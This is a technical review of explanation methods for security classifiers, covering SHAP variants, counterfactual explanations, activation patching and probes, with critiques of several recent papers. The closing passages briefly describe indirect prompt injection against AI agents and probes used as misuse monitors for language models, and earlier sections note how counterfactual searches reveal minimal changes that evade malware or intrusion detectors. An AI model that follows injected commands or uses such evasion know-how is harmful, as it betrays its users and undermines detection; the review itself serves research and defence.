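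The two numbers differ because of confounding. Packing is a common cause of B and R, so they tend to occur together although neither affects the other. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the correction for an output Y with three causes that share a hidden common cause:

E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] = Σ E[Y | x₁, x₂, x₃] · P(x₂, x₃)

The sum runs over all values of x₂ and x₃, weighted by how common they are overall. Weighting them by how common they are among cases with X₁ = x₁ would give the ordinary conditional expectation, which is still confounded.

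### A cause in the model and a cause in the world

A trained classifier is a very simple causal system in which the inputs cause the output by construction, and changing one input leaves the others unchanged. Janzing and colleagues distinguish an object's true features from the numbers fed into the model. The two are normally equal, but an analyst can change any input and run the model again without knowing anything about packing or malware.

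The files and labels come from a different system, in which an author's purpose affects whether they pack a program, packing makes the program's bytes look random, and antivirus products examine the file and label it.

The features that cause a classifier's decision can differ from the causes of an app being malicious or harmless. In the Drebin-type model, the address play.google.com counted towards "benign", though its presence doesn't make an app harmless. The downloads that make Gappusin apps malicious hardly appeared in Drebin's features.

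A feature that has nothing to do with malice can still make a model more accurate. Suppose a network detector uses the number of connections a computer makes and the hour of the day. Malware is equally active at all hours, but people cause more connections at noon than at 3 a.m. The hour alone is useless for detecting malware, but it helps when combined with the number of connections, because 500 connections are more suspicious at 3 a.m. than at noon. The connection count is a collider, a common effect of malware and the hour, and holding a collider fixed makes its causes informative about each other.

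*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows that such effects can make Shapley values misleading even with two features, and that data alone cannot correct them. The paper's alternative uses a causal graph of the data. On some of the paper's datasets, switching to this method made associations between features and the outcome disappear or reverse.

Changing a model's input can reveal a cause in the world under strict conditions. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study the average change in a model's prediction when one feature goes from 0 to 1 and the others stay the same. They prove that this change is nonzero exactly for the direct causes of the outcome if four things hold:

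- The statistical dependencies in the data match the causal graph.
- The model has learned the probability of the outcome given the features precisely.
- There are no unobserved variables.
- None of the features is an effect of the outcome.

If the outcome is malicious purpose, the last condition fails, because much of a malicious file's content results from its author's purpose. The condition is more plausible if the outcome is the antivirus label, since scanners compute the label from the file. The test could then show what the scanners respond to. But scanners may also use information that the feature vector lacks, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that a causal reading is impossible if an unobserved direct cause has no cause or effect among the features. With most malware datasets, then, changing a model's input gives good evidence about the model but only weak evidence about malware.

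### Two ways to remove a feature

To compute v(S), the two main versions of SHAP fill in the features outside S differently:

- Conditional SHAP, also called observational, averages the score over files that match the known features: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
- Interventional SHAP, also called marginal, keeps the known features and takes the missing ones from files chosen at random: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

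Suppose a detector outputs B and ignores R, and an analyst wants to explain its score of 1 for a file with B = R = 1. The two methods disagree about one of the four values they need:

| Known features | Conditional v(S) | Interventional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B and R | 1 | 1 |

Two features can be added in two orders. Under conditional SHAP, B raises the score by 0.5 if it comes first and by 0.1 if it comes second, so its attribution is 0.3. R raises it by 0.4 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second, so its attribution is 0.2. Under interventional SHAP, B gets 0.5 and R gets 0. Both pairs of attributions add up to 0.5, the difference between this file's score and the average.

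When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, they defined it with conditional expectations but approximated these with interventional ones, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right definition, because an analyst who asks how an input contributed to the output wants to know what happens when someone sets that input. For a model's inputs, the do-operator gives exactly the interventional formula. Janzing and colleagues therefore warn against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

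Their argument is persuasive for questions about evasion. An attribution of 0.2 suggests that renaming the section would lower the score, but the detector would still output 1.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, explains where the 0.2 comes from. If the calculation always added the cause before its effect, R would get 0.4 and B 0.1 if R caused B. If B caused R, R would get 0 and B 0.5. The averages are 0.2 for R and 0.3 for B, the same as conditional SHAP. So conditional SHAP in effect averages the results of two incompatible causal assumptions, both of which are false in the packing model.

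### The case for respecting the data

Interventional SHAP also has a serious problem, because it combines features from unrelated files and can produce off-manifold inputs. In the packing model, B and R disagree in 10% of files, but in half of the combinations formed by drawing them independently. With hundreds of related features, many combinations may be impossible, and the model's scores for them are arbitrary.

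*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows how interventional SHAP can fail, using artificial data with a known correct explanation. Each data point had 20 features, all noisy readings of the same hidden 0 or 1. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A detector learned to identify the outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation should give those five features the largest attributions, but interventional SHAP failed to do so for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. Interventional SHAP did badly because mixing two normal points often creates the same kind of clash between features that makes a point an outlier. This is a concern for anyone who uses it to explain an intrusion detector that looks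 for unusual combinations of features.

Frye and colleagues' other experiment is more ambiguous. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it to reduce its dependence on the person's sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, yet interventional SHAP gave sex an overall importance of zero in that network. Conditional SHAP explained both networks similarly. Frye and colleagues count this against interventional SHAP, but the zero is informative. Changing only the entry for sex has little or no effect on the adjusted network, which can still infer sex from the other features. Likewise, a malware detector could ignore play.google.com and still recognise apps from Google Play by other strings, so a developer who wants to rule out dependence on the app market needs to check both play.google.com and those other strings.

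Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional SHAP also gave importance to body mass index, which the model didn't use. They then tested both methods on two tasks.

In the first, a model predicted whether loan applicants would default. Setting each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values lowered the predicted risk much more when the ranking came from interventional SHAP. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly the change the test measures. But the test does match what a rejected applicant wants to know.

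In the second task, the researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 than interventional SHAP did when the model was one that tends to pick a single gene from a correlated group. Interventional SHAP did about as well as that when it was used with a model that spreads its weights over the group. That model took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

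Six years later, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly argues that interventional values suit debugging and causal questions about the model, while conditional values measure how predictive a feature is in the data. The two kinds of values match only when the features are independent. For explaining why a security classifier flagged a file, interventional SHAP is the better default, but its inputs should be checked for realism.

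A natural compromise is to intervene but ignore unrealistic inputs. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, define such a method, ManifoldShap:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ 𝒵]

Here 𝒵 is the region of realistic inputs, which a separate classifier can learn to recognise. If 𝒵 contains all four combinations of B and R, B gets 0.5 and R gets 0 in the packing example, as before. If 𝒵 contains only the combinations where B and R are equal, setting R to 1 leaves only inputs with B = 1. B and R then get 0.25 each, although the model still ignores R. A strict definition of "realistic" can therefore bring back the problem the intervention was meant to solve.

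In practice, the software often determines which SHAP method an analyst uses. The SHAP library's explainer for tree-based models uses the interventional method if the user supplies background data. Otherwise, it follows the paths through the trees and weights each branch by the number of training examples that took it. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) show in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* that this path-dependent method estimates neither conditional nor interventional SHAP values. They built two trees that give the same output for every input, yet for some inputs the method ranked a different feature first in each tree. An analyst who doesn't supply background data may therefore get an explanation that depends on the model's structure as well as its outputs.

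Clarity ratings are a poor guide here. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a version that draws each missing feature separately as the clearest. That version breaks even the dependencies that interventional SHAP preserves, so it produces more unrealistic inputs.

### Causal Shapley values

Interventional SHAP treats a model's inputs as if changing one could never affect another. In practice, changing one input often does affect others. For example, adding an object to a PDF makes the file bigger. A detector that uses only file size would therefore respond to the added object, but interventional SHAP would attribute nothing to the number of objects.

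*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) defines v(S) as E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], as Janzing and colleagues do, but applies the do-operator to the world's causal graph, so setting one feature also changes the features it affects. For each order of adding features, it splits a feature's contribution into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the average score when the feature takes its value and the distribution of the unknown features stays the same. The indirect effect is the further change when setting the feature shifts that distribution.

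The results for the same detector and file now depend on how B and R are related:

| Method and causal graph | B | R |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP, no graph needed | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP, no graph needed | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Causal, B and R share a cause | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal, B causes R | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal, R causes B | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Causal, R causes B and always comes first | 0.1 | 0.4 |

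In the last two rows, R's whole contribution is indirect, because the detector doesn't use R but setting R to 1 would make B = 1 more likely. The last row uses an asymmetric version, which gives a root cause all the credit for its indirect effect. Heskes and colleagues think this version may suit events with a clear order in time, but warn that it is more sensitive to mistakes in the graph.

A test of causal Shapley values used data on bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13°C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and a model predicted 6,117 rentals for the first day and 6,241 for the second. Interventional SHAP gave nearly the same explanation for both predictions, attributing them mainly to temperature. Causal Shapley values also attributed part of each prediction to the season, because 13°C is cool for October and warm for December.

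The method needs only a partial order, such as "season comes before weather", rather than a complete graph, and a judgement about whether related features within a group share a cause or affect each other. If all the features belong to one group with a common cause, setting one does not change the others, and the results are the same as those of interventional SHAP. This may be true of many static malware features, since packing, the compiler and the habits of a malware family's developers affect many of them at once. Causal Shapley values would add most where one feature directly changes another, as in the PDF example. In such cases, an adversary's change to the first feature also affects the score through the second.

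### SHAP on Windows malware

*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) applies this dispute to static features of Windows programs. These features fall into groups such as counts of each byte value, measures of randomness, text strings, sections and imported functions. All the groups describe the same file, so they are seldom independent. The paper's argument rests on four lemmas, the first about interventional SHAP and the other three about conditional SHAP.

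**Lemma 1 (mixing files can change the distribution).** Suppose some feature groups come from one real file and the rest come from another, chosen independently. If the two sets of groups are dependent in real files, the mixtures have a different distribution from real files.

The proof uses mutual information, which measures how far the joint distribution of the two parts is from the product of their separate distributions. It is zero only if the joint distribution equals the product. The mixtures follow the product, so if the mutual information is positive, their distribution differs from that of real files.

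The lemma does not establish Mohseni and colleagues' conclusion that interventional SHAP tests the model on combinations that no real program would have. In the packing example, all four combinations of B and R occur in real files, and mixing only changes how often they occur. Showing that a combination is impossible requires rules about the file format, like those that El-Mahmoud and colleagues wrote for network traffic.

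**Lemma 2: redundant features share the credit.** Suppose m features each reveal the same hidden factor completely, and the model uses only one of them. Conditional SHAP gives every one of them the same attribution:

φ = (f(x) − E[f(X)]) / m

This holds because the first of these features to become known reveals all the others, so it moves the score from its average to its final value and the rest add nothing. Each feature comes first in 1/m of the orders, so each gets 1/m of the credit. If R were a perfect copy of B in the example, each would get 0.25. With four perfect copies, B and its copies would each get 0.1.

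**Lemma 3: an unused feature can get credit.** Suppose the model's output is g(B) and R merely carries some information about B. Conditional SHAP gives R

φ_R = ½ · (E[g(B) | R = r] − E[g(B)])

If B is already known, R adds nothing, because B alone determines the score. If R comes first, it changes the expected score by the amount in brackets. Averaging over the two orders gives the formula. In the packing example, the result is ½ · (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2.

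**Lemma 4.** R's attribution can have opposite signs in two datasets, even for the same model and file. By the same formula, the attribution is positive if the expected score given R = r is above the dataset's average score, and negative if it is below. For example, if P(B=1 | R=1) were 0.1 in another dataset, with P(B=1) still 0.5, R's attribution would be −0.2.

These proofs are correct, but the behaviour was already known. Janzing and colleagues' 2019 example is Lemma 2 with m = 2, and the body mass index result illustrates Lemma 3. Lemmas 2 to 4 apply only to conditional SHAP, which the SHAP library's explainer for tree-based models does not compute.

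Mohseni and colleagues then trained two kinds of tree-based detector, LightGBM and XGBoost, on each of the datasets EMBER-2018, EMBER-2024 and BODMAS. All six detectors were accurate, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.953 and 0.996, where 1 is perfect.

The first experiment measured how strongly the feature groups depend on each other. In EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, byte counts, randomness and strings formed a correlated cluster. This makes the lemmas' conditions plausible, but the experiment did not test whether unused features received credit or changed sign.

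For EMBER-2024, the researchers instead measured synergy, which is how much more information two feature groups give about the prediction together than separately. They found the largest values, about 0.20 bits, among groups that describe the file's structure and digital signature, and treat this as support for Lemma 1. But independent features can also have synergy. For example, if a label is 1 when two independent, fair coin flips differ and 0 otherwise, neither flip alone gives any information about the label, but both together determine it, so the synergy is one full bit. Yet mixing flips from different cases creates no unusual combinations. The EMBER-2024 groups are very likely dependent, since they describe the same files, but this measurement does not show it.

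### Did the model use the copies?

The second experiment added exact copies of features to EMBER-2018. In the main test, each of 20 features had one copy. By Lemma 2, the originals should lose half their attribution. With LightGBM, their total attribution fell by 49.5%, from 4.08 to 2.061, and the copies received 2.262.

In a further test with 0 to 100 copies, the originals lost an average of 44.6% of their attribution with LightGBM and 37.9% with XGBoost. The XGBoost results were erratic, with a median loss of 28.9%. Some feature groups lost more than 80%, while others briefly gained. Accuracy stayed the same throughout.

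Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed and say that the copies received credit although the detectors did not need them. This would be a striking failure if the detectors had never used the copies. However, the results strongly suggest that the researchers retrained the detectors after adding the copies, though the paper doesn't mention it.

The most direct evidence is that they attribute the LightGBM results to how the trees distribute splits among identical features, and the XGBoost results to how the algorithm breaks ties between them. A tree-based model chooses its splits during training, so a detector that was already trained could not split on a new column.

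The credit that the copies received also suggests that the model used them. Filom and colleagues prove that interventional SHAP gives exactly zero to a feature the model doesn't use. The path-dependent version also gives zero to a feature on which no tree splits. So if Mohseni and colleagues used either version, the trees must have split on the copies.

With LightGBM, the loss levelled off between 40% and 50% as the number of copies grew. True conditional SHAP could have given credit to unused copies, but the loss should then have kept rising, to 90% with nine copies of each feature and 99% with 99. Mohseni and colleagues attribute the plateau to additional copies entering few or no splits, which again assumes that the trees could choose among them.

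If the detectors were refitted, they used the copies. Changing only the copy could then change the score, so the copy should receive an attribution. The close match with the predicted 0.50 is weak evidence for Lemma 2, because a training algorithm that used two identical columns equally often would produce about the same loss under interventional SHAP. The experiment shows that interchangeable features share credit. A test of whether unused features receive credit would keep the trained model unchanged, add columns it does not use, and compute conditional SHAP.

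Splitting credit among related features can still mislead an analyst. If a detector relies heavily on randomness in a file but spreads that reliance over twenty related features, each may rank below a less important feature that has no substitutes. Attributing the score to the related features as a group avoids this. Filom and colleagues point to earlier findings that grouping also makes attributions more stable. The analyst still has to decide which features belong together, and a correlation table helps with that only if it is computed from the same kind of files that the detector will scan in use.

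## Testing a decision by changing inputs or internal activations

An attribution divides a score among features, but it doesn't show which changes would flip the label. In the linear toy detector, SEND_SMS has the largest attribution for the app with all three features, but it isn't necessary for the malware label. Removing only SEND_SMS leaves a score of 0.5, and the detector still labels the app malware. For a detector with a curved boundary, the only reliable way to find out whether a feature is necessary is to change the input and check the label. Researchers can also change a neural network's internal activations to see how a feature's effect reaches the output.

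### The smallest change that flips the label

A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of an input that gets a different label and otherwise stays as close to the original as possible. Finding one is an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) having the desired label and x′ ∈ 𝒟

Here d is a distance, such as the number of changed features, and 𝒟 is the set of plausible inputs. *CF-OPT* (2024) includes such a set in the problem but notes that researchers have not agreed on what makes an alternative plausible.

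If we can only remove features, the toy app with all three has two smallest counterfactuals. Removing SEND_SMS and the address gives a score of −1.0, and removing SEND_SMS and READ_PHONE_STATE gives −0.5.

Without the plausibility condition, finding a counterfactual explanation is the same problem an attacker solves to find an adversarial input. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) defines both as the closest input that the network puts in a different class. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods for finding the two are equivalent. They also derived upper bounds on how much the results can differ, and checked these bounds on real datasets.

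To see the difference, add the hypothetical fourth feature from earlier, a harmless permission with a weight of −3.0. There are now two ways to bring the app's score down to −0.5:

| Change | Features changed | Score | Can the app still commit text-message fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove SEND_SMS and READ_PHONE_STATE | 2 | −0.5 | No |
| Add the harmless permission | 1 | −0.5 | Yes |

Removing the two features makes the fraud impossible, so "benign" becomes a reasonable label. Adding the permission leaves the fraud intact, so the result is an adversarial input. A search for the smallest change would return the adversarial input because it needs only one change. A developer can learn from this result that one unused permission can outweigh three signs of malware, but an analyst would be wrong to conclude that adding the permission makes the app harmless.

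Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two concepts formally differ in their relation to the true label and in how far they can be from the original input. Distance matters a great deal for an explanation because a list of 200 changes is hard to follow, but a malware author can make that many if the program still works.

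Plausibility separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial inputs less well in security than elsewhere. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, notes that research on adversarial inputs rarely considers whether the altered input resembles real data. That fairly describes research on images, but a malware author has to deliver a working file, and Pierazzi and colleagues made plausibility one of their constraints on attacks. *CF-OPT* relies on the plausibility condition to keep explanations from being adversarial inputs, but the app with the extra permission would easily meet it. Someone has to check whether the malicious function still works after the change, because the classifier can't.

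### Necessary and sufficient features

Flipping one app's label shows what matters for that app. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, define scores that also work for groups of cases. Their examples are mostly loan decisions, but the definitions carry over to malware:

- Necessity = Pr(the label would be benign without X | X is present, the label is malware, k)
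- Sufficiency = Pr(the label would be malware with X | X is absent, the label is benign, k)

Here the context k can be anything from all apps to one particular app. A third score, necessity and sufficiency together, is the probability that an app in the context would be malware with X and benign without it.

The toy detector's eight labels follow a simple rule. An app is malware if it has SEND_SMS, or if it has both of the other features. If all eight apps are equally common, the scores are:

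| Feature | Attribution in the full app | Necessity | Sufficiency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEND_SMS | 2.0 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Suspicious address | 1.5 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| READ_PHONE_STATE | 1.0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Four apps have the SEND_SMS permission, and the classifier labels all four as malware. Removing the permission changes the label to benign for three of them, so its necessity is 3/4. Adding it to any of the three apps originally labeled benign changes that app's label to malware, so its sufficiency is 1.

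The address and READ_PHONE_STATE have equal scores despite their different attributions because they play the same part in the rule, and the extra 0.5 for the address never changes a label. Unlike the attributions, the scores depend on the threshold. If the operator raises it from 0 to 0.75, as in the earlier example, the necessity of SEND_SMS rises to 1 and its sufficiency falls to 3/4. An app now needs SEND_SMS to be classified as malware, but SEND_SMS alone is no longer enough.

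For the single app with all three features, each feature has a necessity of zero, because removing any one of them leaves the label unchanged. Galhotra and colleagues also define the scores for sets of features, and the pair SEND_SMS and READ_PHONE_STATE has a necessity of 1.

Counting like this requires a detector that the analyst can run on any input, and features that change independently. Galhotra and colleagues address a harder case, where the analyst has only records of past inputs and decisions, and changing one attribute may change others. Computing the scores exactly would normally require every structural equation and the distribution of the hidden causes, which analysts seldom know. If they know only the causal graph, they can still use the records to compute upper and lower bounds, as long as the effect of the intervention can be identified from the data and the context k contains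 nothing that the inputs affect.

Exact values need two stronger assumptions:

- **Monotonicity.** Changing X in one direction never flips the decision the other way. If adding a feature makes some apps malware, it must not make any app benign.
- **A backdoor set.** The records contain enough other variables, C, to account for all the confounding between X and the detector's inputs.

Necessity is then

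(Σ Pr(benign | c, X absent, k) · Pr(c | X present, k) − Pr(benign | X present, k)) / Pr(malware | X present, k)

where the sum runs over the values c of C. In the toy example, half of the apps with the suspicious address would be benign without it, a quarter are benign already, and three quarters are malware. This gives (1/2 − 1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3, the same as by counting. Without monotonicity, the bounds allow anything from 1/3 to 2/3, because removing the address might have turned a benign app into malware.

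Any linear detector is monotone in each feature if the features change independently. A nonlinear detector may not be, since the same feature can be suspicious in one kind of program and normal in another. If an analyst can run the detector, doing so is usually better than estimating its scores from logs. Estimating from logs requires a backdoor set, the variables to adjust for to remove confounding, which is harder to obtain for malware because it would have to cover shared causes such as packing.

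### Counterfactual network flows

Marino, Wickramasinghe and Manic (2018), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explainable AI in Intrusion Detection Systems*, used the attacker's search to explain a detector's mistakes. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network on NSL-KDD to tell apart normal traffic, denial-of-service attacks and probes. The two models were right about 93.6% and 95.5% of the test connections. For each mislabelled connection x₀, the researchers looked for the closest x̂ that the model labels correctly:

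minimise (x̂ − x₀)ᵀ Q (x̂ − x₀), subject to x̂ getting the correct label and x_min ≤ x̂ ≤ x_max

The matrix Q weights changes in each feature, and the limits are the lowest and highest values in the training data. The explanation is the average difference between x₀ and x̂. For normal connections that the models misclassified as denial-of-service attacks, it pointed to many connections to the same host, short durations and few successful logins. All of these misclassified connections had a recorded duration of zero seconds. An expert would also find that pattern suspicious, so the mistake is understandable.

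The limits keep each feature within its usual range, but they don't rule out impossible combinations of values. The changes were also tiny. In a two-dimensional plot, the altered connections almost completely covered the originals. For an attack the model had missed, this means a slightly different record would have been detected. The same pair of records also shows how small a change to a detected record would be enough to evade the detector.

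Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion Based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection*, aimed for more realistic alternatives. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic data, in this case records of network flows. To explain an attack, their method adds noise to its record, then removes the noise in steps while steering the record towards both the benign class and the original. A second round of training, called distillation, reduced the number of steps from 2,500 to 250.

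The method was compared with earlier ones on three datasets, using 1,000 explained attacks per dataset and averaging results over five runs. The earlier methods included DiCE, which finds several alternatives by making random changes, and VCNet, which trains a generator together with the classifier.

| Dataset | Method | Attacks with a valid counterfactual | Features changed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
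| UNSW-NB15 (34 features) | Distilled diffusion | 100% | 17.9 | 0.92 |
| | DiCE | 99% | 33.2 | 2.14 |
| | VCNet | 97% | 34.0 | Under 0.001 |
| CIC-DDoS-2019 (32 features) | Distilled diffusion | 99% | 16.3 | 1.65 |
| | DiCE | 4% | 3.8 | 2.80 |
| | VCNet | 97% | 20.2 | Under 0.001 |
| CICIDS-2017 (49 features) | Distilled diffusion | 100% | 30.7 | 0.54 |
| | DiCE | 100% | 3.6 | 35.93 |
| | VCNet | 93% | 30.0 | Under 0.001 |

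A counterfactual is valid if the classifier labels it benign. The diffusion method was fast and nearly always found a valid counterfactual. A widely used implementation of the basic optimisation found none on any of the datasets. The times are for one explanation, or for one group of explanations if the method produces several at once.

The diffusion method changed more than half of the features on all three datasets. A list of changes to 31 of 49 features doesn't help an analyst much, although Galwaduge and Samarabandu describe the method's explanations as minimal. On CICIDS-2017, DiCE needed fewer than four changes but took 36 seconds.

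The results also include unrealistic records, even though the diffusion method scored well on plausibility. The paper measures plausibility with the local outlier factor, which checks whether a record lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do. In a sample of five counterfactuals for one attack in CIC-DDoS-2019, all five have a single packet and a duration of one microsecond, but a rate of 0.04 packets per second instead of a million. In two of them, the forward packets add up to 77,926 bytes although the longest has a length of zero. Rules like those that El-Mahmoud and colleagues wrote for network traffic would reject all five.

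Galwaduge and Samarabandu fitted a decision tree to separate attacks from their counterfactuals and turned it into rules for filtering traffic. They describe the rules as effective filters in the abstract but acknowledge in the discussion that they did not evaluate the filtering. If the counterfactuals are not real flows, a rule that separates them from attacks may not separate attacks from ordinary traffic.

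### Verified edits to text

In text, a person or a language model can often remove a pattern and keep the meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, built an automatic test on this basis for whether a text classifier uses a shortcut. It has four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
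2. A statistical test checks whether each pattern is associated with a label, with a correction for the number of tests. The association must then appear again in a separate part of the data.
3. A screening step looks at examples that contain the pattern but do not have its usual label. The pattern stays in if the classifier wrongly predicts that label more often there than in examples without the pattern.
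4. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern and keep the correct label. The line of code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks the meaning. Rejected edits go back for another attempt.

For each accepted pair, the researchers compute

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

where "label" is the one associated with the pattern. They conclude that the classifier uses the pattern if the average shift is below a negative threshold (−0.03 for the inference task) and a paired t-test finds it significant.

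Ravuru and Srivastava tested this mainly on natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the dataset MNLI, the word "never" is associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 2.86. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, they verified nine on the language model BERT and six on RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining. A strong association in the data is poor evidence that a model relies on a pattern. Neither model used the pattern that combines "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio was 10.01.

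In a dataset of toxic comments, six of the ten patterns contained words for demographic groups. When an edit could remove several patterns at once, both models used all ten. When each edit removed only one pattern, nine passed the test on BERT.

In sentiment classification, none of the tested patterns passed. The statistical tests had found ten strongly associated patterns in each of two review datasets, but only five in one and eight in the other had enough examples to test. The average shifts were −0.0026 and −0.0067. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words like "excellent" are part of what the task measures. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so they presumably left or added other words that express it. The test can therefore detect only reliance on a pattern beyond its contribution to the meaning, and the result doesn't show that the classifier ignores these words. The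 sentiment experiment also used only one model and one training run.

In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. If the other six had all made a confident classifier correctly change its prediction, they alone would have produced an average shift of −0.06, twice the threshold. Small shifts may therefore come from edits that changed the correct label. Edits that remove several patterns at once also overstate the effect of each.

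None of these experiments involved malware, phishing or prompt injection. Toxicity detection comes closest, and the method should transfer most easily to classifiers that read emails or prompts. Step 4 would be much harder for malware. A line of code can easily test a program's strings, but a language model can't confirm that an edited program still runs and does harm just by reading it.

Counterfactual examples may also help repair a classifier. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that adding them to the training data was the most consistently effective of the corrections it compared, though only for image classifiers.

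### Changing activations inside a network

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a new list of numbers, called activations. In ablation, a researcher replaces some activations with zero, or with their average over many inputs, and runs the rest of the network as usual. In activation patching, the researcher replaces them with activations from another input. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes a common version of patching. The researcher runs the network on a clean input it gets right and a corrupted input it gets wrong. Then they copy one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and check whether the output improves.

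The curved toy detector can serve as a small network. Let h₁ = x₁·x₂, which is 1 if the app has both SEND_SMS and the address, and let h₂ = x₃. The score is then 3h₁ + h₂ − 2.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: all three features | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Corrupted: SEND_SMS missing | 0 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Corrupted, with h₁ from the clean run | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Corrupted, with h₂ from the clean run | 0 | 1 | −1.0 |

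Patching estimates an indirect effect, which is the part of an input's effect that passes through a particular component:

IE(h) = f(corrupted input, with h from the clean run) − f(corrupted input)

The indirect effect of SEND_SMS is 3.0 through h₁ and zero through h₂. Its total effect is also 3.0, so all of it passes through h₁. The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, and *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) uses the two names for the same technique.

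A component can affect the score even if its indirect effect is zero. Patching h₂ does not change the score here because both apps have READ_PHONE_STATE, so h₂ is the same in both runs. But ablating h₂ lowers the score by 1.0. Patching shows which components transmit the difference between two inputs to the score, so the result depends on which inputs the researcher compares.

Patching one component at a time can also miss interactions. Suppose component A feeds component B, B normally copies A, and both start at 0. Let a and b be their values. One theory is that the output is b, and another is that it is b + a(b − a). Both theories predict an output of 1 if a researcher sets A to 1, which makes B 1 as well, or sets only B to 1. Patching either component alone with any other value also fails to separate the theories. Setting A to 1 while holding B at 0 does separate them, because they then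 predict 0 and −1.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) proves a general version of this result and measures how much it matters in three language models. In 171 of 185 runs, patching both components together made their interaction more than ten times as visible, in mean square. But the practical consequences may be modest. In a well-known circuit of GPT-2 small, changing an upstream component altered the effect of a downstream one by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. The risk of error is greatest when predicting the result of changing several components from measurements of each one alone.

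### When a network contains a signal it does not use

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that such methods mainly reveal what someone can decode, not whether the network uses it. Suppose the toy network also had a component h₃ = x₂ that did not affect the score. A probe could read from h₃ with perfect accuracy whether an app contains the suspicious address, but ablating h₃ would not change the score.

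One way to test whether a network uses a fact is to remove the direction in its activations that a probe reads, and see whether the network performs worse. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this test can miss a fact the network needs. If the network stores the fact twice and the probe reads one copy, removing that copy leaves the other intact, so the output may not change.

Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones so far. After Jiang removed the direction a probe had used, a newly trained probe was about as accurate as the original in every case tested. Jiang then kept removing directions until no linear probe could beat chance. This reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Most of the models' performance on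 the task therefore depended on signals that had looked irrelevant. Even this method can miss information that the network stores nonlinearly.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes have developed from diagnostic tools into monitors for misuse, which need little extra compute because they reuse the language model's activations. Such a probe is itself a security classifier. It can be accurate whether or not the language model acts on the signal it detects, so its accuracy doesn't explain why the language model behaves as it does.

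### Prompt injection and vulnerable code

Few studies seem to have applied ablation or patching to security classifiers. The closest examples from 2025 and 2026 concern AI agents that read malicious instructions and a language model that looks for flaws in code, rather than malware or phishing detectors.

Indirect prompt injection places commands in material that an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an agent's model distinguishes the user's commands from commands that are part of a document. A probe on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B separated the two with an area under the ROC curve of 0.924, even when quotation marks pointed to the wrong answer. A classifier that used only length, position, punctuation and format scored 0.508, about chance.

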